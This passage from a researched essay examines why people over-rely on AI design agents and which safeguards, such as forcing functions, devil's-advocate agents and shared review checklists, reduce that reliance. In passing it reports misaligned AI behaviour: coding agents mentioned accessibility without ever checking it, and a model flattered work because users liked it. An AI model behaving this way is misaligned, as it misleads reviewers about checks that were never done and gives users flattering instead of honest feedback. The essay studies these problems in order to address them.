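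*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) shows which planted faults would be realistic. In the study, coding agents built 90 websites from written instructions. Of these, 80 did everything the instructions required, but none was fully accessible to people with disabilities. Sites had an average of 80 elements that broke accessibility rules. All 90 had text or graphics with too little contrast, and other common faults included missing labels and controls that didn't work from a keyboard.

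A reviewer who clicked through most of these sites would have found nothing broken. The agents' reasoning mentioned accessibility in nearly half of the runs where that reasoning was readable, but no agent ran an accessibility check without extra instructions. A reviewer who saw such a mention might wrongly assume the agent had checked.

Planted faults can work in creative tasks too. At the end of their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to list new uses for a household object and gave them AI suggestions, some of which were impossible. People can reasonably disagree about which use is most original, but accepting an impossible one is a mistake. With a design agent, the planted fault might be a layout that cannot fit on the phone it is meant for.

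Tests with end users show whether a fault matters. Huq and colleagues had blind people try some of the websites, and the participants' difficulties supported the results of the automated checks. For a sign-up flow, researchers could test three versions with customers: the agent's original, the designer's edit of it, and one the designer made alone. If customers do better with the original than with the edited version, the designer relied on the agent too little.

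Experts can rate the remaining qualities, provided they don't know who made which version. Everett and colleagues had two physicians grade every answer blind against an agreed list of criteria, and the physicians' scores matched closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Designers would probably agree less about taste. If experts often disagree about which of two screens is better, researchers shouldn't count choosing either as over-reliance.

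None of these methods detects a loss of variety, because each screen may be good even if a hundred teams ship the same one. To detect that loss, researchers have to compare designs with one another. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) measures how similar a person's text is to an AI's suggestions, and the same kind of score could compare layouts, colours and typefaces. It needs a baseline from designers working without AI, since most sign-up screens have an e-mail field near the top whether or not AI was used.

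*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* points out that a generated interface always contains decisions the user never requested. Researchers could list the decisions in a finished screen and ask the designer whether they chose to keep each one. A feature the designer neither asked for nor noticed is better evidence of unexamined acceptance than one they can defend.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

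As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the label, the opinions and the stakes independently while keeping the designs the same. Raees and Papangelis note that reliance may change as people use a system, which a single session can't show. A better experiment could run for six weeks and have designers and non-designers review and edit prepared screens for several products.

Random assignment would divide the participants in three ways:

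- **Label.** Half would work with a "design tool" and half with an "AI teammate". Both groups would hear that the AI drafted the screens and had been in use for six months, which avoids the differences in authorship and experience in the study of managers.
- **Opinions.** Both versions of the agent would give the same facts, such as how many people abandon long forms. Only one would say which screen it preferred and defend its choice.
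- **Shared stakes.** Everyone would earn the same amount for each improvement in their own final screens. Half would also earn a bonus based on how well the agent's other work performed, and the rest would receive a fixed payment of about the same size. Catching a fault would then be worth the same to everyone.

The agent could answer questions but not redraw the screens, so that every group judged the same work. This restriction makes it less like a real design agent.

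About one screen in ten would contain a planted fault. Any careful reviewer could spot some of these, such as a price that changes between screens. Others would conflict with the brief, such as a missing identity check. The agent would also make some good but unusual recommendations, so that rejecting everything unfamiliar would lower a person's score. On some tasks people would sketch their own version before seeing the agent's, so that researchers could calculate the weight of advice. On others they would see the agent's version first, as they usually do at work.

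The other causes could also vary at random. Some people would see faultless work for the first two weeks, while others would see the same faults early. Deadlines, access to an automatic fault checker and the promise of a second reviewer could change from task to task.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| People with an "AI teammate" miss more faults but think it no more competent than others do | Colleague relationship |
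| The label has an effect only until researchers account for how competent the agent seems | Implied skill |
| People with shared stakes accept more of the agent's choices, whatever its label | Interdependence |
| Voiced opinions raise acceptance of good and bad recommendations alike | Persuasion |
| A faultless start leads people to miss more faults later | Track record |
| Non-designers miss many more faults than designers, except those that conflict with the brief | Lack of skill |
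| People miss more faults under tight deadlines and fewer with the automatic checker | Saved effort |
| People miss more faults when they see the agent's version before sketching their own | Automation bias or fixation |
| People miss more faults when they expect a second reviewer | Responsibility passed on |

Several of these results could occur together, so the size of each effect would matter more than whether it exists. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the effect among managers at companies with listed agents. They would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the label's effect with and without shared stakes.

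Researchers should also ask people every week how much the agent feels like a colleague. If people miss more faults after that feeling grows, even when the agent's recent work has been no better than usual, the relationship may be making them careless. If the feeling grows only after a run of good screens, it may just reflect how well the agent has done.

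## How can a design agent voice opinions without being followed uncritically?

No experiment has yet separated the causes of deference, so a company that uses a design agent has to choose safeguards without knowing exactly why its designers defer. Some safeguards could help whatever the cause, because they make the designer form a view or answer an objection. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly on tasks with a right answer.

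### Deciding before seeing the agent's view

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick judgement and makes the user think before going on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first version, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. None of the three clearly outperformed the others, so the table combines them.

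| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing people to think reduced their over-reliance on the AI, but much of it remained, and overall accuracy did not rise. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing function and 72% without one, as estimated from the averages. That gap may be due to chance, but people who think harder about advice may well reject some good advice.

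Participants found the forcing versions more complex. They also trusted those versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is better evidence of a trade-off.

A designer can decide first by making a ten-minute sketch, then compare the agent's polished screens with it. Deciding first makes less sense for someone whose judgement is much poorer than the agent's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored higher when they saw the AI's view first.

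### Questioning the plan and declaring a bias

Someone who can't sketch a good screen can still question the agent's reasoning. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both and some did neither.

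People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults, and people who answered the "what if" question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was clear, but neither differed clearly from people who had no prompt. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to reverse the ranking. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, where the raw figures show them doing worse, so the model may have been predicting mistakes rather than correct answers. If so, the analysis also supports looking for assumptions. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback would probably have chosen the less effective prompt.

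An agent can also declare its leanings in advance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), some of the 149 participants saw a chart of an AI's supposed values on matters such as trust and religion before they wrote with its help. This reduced the share of the final text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to those values, so the chart seems to have made people write more for themselves rather than helped them spot slanted suggestions. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about an assistant's bias did not stop their opinions from shifting. A notice that an agent tends to choose terracotta might therefore lead designers to change more of its work, but it may not keep their own taste from shifting.

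### Agents that argue the other side

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added an LLM-powered one to groups that were using an AI's forecasts to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It argued against either the AI's forecast or the group's majority view, and it either asked questions only at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

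The devil's advocate that opposed the AI and kept replying significantly improved appropriate reliance, while arguing against the majority had no clear effect. The improvement came mainly on cases that resembled the AI's training data, not on Black defendants with few earlier crimes, a group missing from that data. The AI was right about that group only 48% of the time. Participants who had this devil's advocate made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a team that judged the tool by how the meeting felt might switch it off.

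Objections can also lead people to reject good advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

Han and Martelaro (2026) ran the test closest to design work in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their own, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and others received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent. Each objection was on a digital sticky note that named a stakeholder. Students working with the agent could mark each objection as useful or not, and choose which decisions it should challenge more strongly.

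Students who used the agent or the written steps reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than those who reflected alone, so some of the benefit did not require an agent. Those with the agent also generated and discarded more ideas than those with the written steps. But Han and Martelaro counted changes and did not measure how well the resulting website would work or whether students accepted bad objections. The agent criticised the students' designs, so the results don't show what happens when an agent criticises its own.

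In a design review, the people with the least power may have the most useful objections. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. When it also reworded the juniors' private objections and posted them as its own, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was glad not to be the only one disagreeing, while another thought the effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same.

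An AI can also help a group without knowing the answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had 138 groups of three choose between job candidates when each member held some facts the others lacked. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the right candidate. With an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, 56.5% did, and participants reported no extra workload. The study did not test the devil's advocate role separately, so its own effect is unknown. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the AI made unanimity much more likely, so some of the gain may come from helping people agree.

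### Offering options instead of a recommendation

A design agent can present several options with their trade-offs, so that the designer has to choose among them instead of just approving a single recommendation. *Beyond Recommender* tested a related approach, in which an "analyzer" supported the decision without directly recommending an answer. This role reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI performed poorly, but when the AI performed well, people with the analyzer missed more good advice than people who got a plain recommendation.

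Offering several options gives little protection if they all share the same mistake. In the meal experiment, the AI listed four replacement ingredients, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour. When the AI had misidentified the main source of carbohydrate, all four replaced the wrong ingredient, and most people who were shown the list immediately accepted that the AI had picked the right ingredient to replace. A design agent could likewise offer three attractive sign-up flows that all leave out the identity check. The experiment had no version with a single replacement, so it can't show whether offering several helped or hurt.

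### Ownership, review and escalation

The organisational remedies have less evidence. Krass, describing the study of managers and AI employees, reports the researchers' advice that the people who deploy an AI should remain responsible for errors. The experiment did not test whether naming a responsible person helps. The nearest evidence is Liu and Wu's trial, in which telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate. Naming someone may therefore make it clear who should check the AI's work without making that person check more carefully.

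The owner also needs the power to change the work. One Microsoft employee told Choudhuri and colleagues that the worst outcome would be for an AI to make the employee's decisions and leave the employee responsible for cleaning up.

Another remedy is to apply the same review standard to all work, whether a person or an agent produced it. With a fixed checklist, an agent's job title would have less influence on how closely reviewers look at its work. The checklist would need to include faults that agents commonly make, such as text with too little contrast, even if human designers make them less often. No experiment described here has tested this approach.

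A company can also limit how often reviewers pass work on for another check. In the study of managers, those reviewing an AI tool's drafts made less than half as many of these requests when a request carried a possible cost. But those managers missed more than half of the errors on average, so many who didn't request a second review probably needed one. They also made the choice after their own review, so the result can't show whether a limit makes people check better. A safer rule, also untested, might be to let reviewers pass on as much work as they like, provided they first record what they checked and what they want the next person to decide.

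### What developers want from their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Anthropic wants Claude to point out when a plan seems mistaken but respect the user's decision, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. A programmer who only wants a working sign-in screen might endorse relying on Claude for it, but someone trying to learn design might not.

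The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model asked to critique someone's work should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. They also say the model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user.

Both documents state intentions, and neither reports experiments on whether users check the model's work more carefully as a result. Models can also fall short of these intentions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini praised work more because users said they liked it.

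### Should a work agent have a name and a personality?

Some researchers would make agents less humanlike. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest toning down expressions of empathy and removing cues such as typing indicators, which make software look like a person composing a reply. They concede that there is little evidence so far that over-reliance on language models causes harm in practice, partly, they say, because it is measured poorly.

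The best experimental evidence against presenting an AI as a colleague comes from managers at companies with AI agents on the organisational chart, who missed more errors when the AI was called an employee. Training models to be warm also made them less accurate. But a video that presented language models as companions did not make people follow an AI's answers more often, and in one experiment, people who found an agent more humanlike changed their answers less.

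The argument for an opinionated agent is that a compliant one withholds criticism the user needs. Ju and Aral's advertising experiment is only weak evidence for this, in that the agents in its most harmful pairings were compliant. The experiments with devil's advocates are stronger evidence that disagreement can improve decisions. Workers also say they want disagreement. One of Choudhuri and colleagues' interviewees wanted an AI to question a plan to delete a code repository, but not to refuse a request without a reason.

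The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Names, job titles and warmth make an agent seem like a person, while candour is about what it tells the user. Respondents to Choudhuri and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether an AI should have many of the warmer qualities, but they were not comparably divided over honesty, showing uncertainty or avoiding flattery. An agent can object to a layout without having a name or sounding like a friend, so a company could remove the persona and keep the criticism.

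People might stop using an agent they find cold. A friendly manner could make criticism easier to accept, but it could also make bad criticism more persuasive. To test both effects, researchers would have to vary friendliness and disagreement separately and include some objections that are wrong.

### One design review, from brief to approval

Here is how a team could combine these remedies for the banking app's sign-up flow. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

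1. **Brief.** The team names one designer as the owner, with authority to reverse any of the agent's choices. The brief lists facts the agent may not know, such as the legal duty to check identity and the many customers over 70.

2. **First sketch.** Before opening the agent, the designer spends ten minutes sketching a flow and arrives at six screens.

3. **Options.** The agent proposes flows of three, four and six screens and gives the trade-offs of each. The three-screen flow is quickest but leaves the identity check until after sign-up. The agent shows its own preference, for three screens, only after the designer has made a provisional choice.

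4. **Assumptions.** The designer asks what would have to be true for three screens to work. The agent has assumed that the bank can check identity later. A compliance officer says it can't, so the designer rules out that option and now favours four screens.

5. **Objections.** The agent argues against the four-screen flow on behalf of particular people. It points out that an older customer may need time to find a passport, and the designer adds a way to save progress and return. It also objects that customers will want to choose a colour theme before they open an account. The designer rejects this because nothing in the brief supports it.

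6. **Review.** Each reviewer writes down their findings before reading the agent's reasons or hearing anyone else's view. They use the same checklist as for screens made by a person, covering contrast, consistent prices, keyboard controls, a way back and the identity check. In the meeting, an assistant summarises the points raised and invites quieter people to add what they know. It does not pass off a junior designer's objection as its own.

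7. **Escalation.** One reviewer isn't sure whether a driving licence is enough to prove identity. They finish their own review, then send that single question to the bank's lawyers. They do not ask the lawyers to look over the whole design.

8. **Approval.** The owner approves four screens and records which of the agent's main suggestions the team accepted or rejected, and why. The team then tests the new flow against the original six-screen sketch with customers, counting both completed sign-ups and customers who are later locked out.

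Most of these steps take people's time, so a team would reserve the full sequence for decisions where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse. For the colour of a button, the designer could look at the agent's suggestion and decide.
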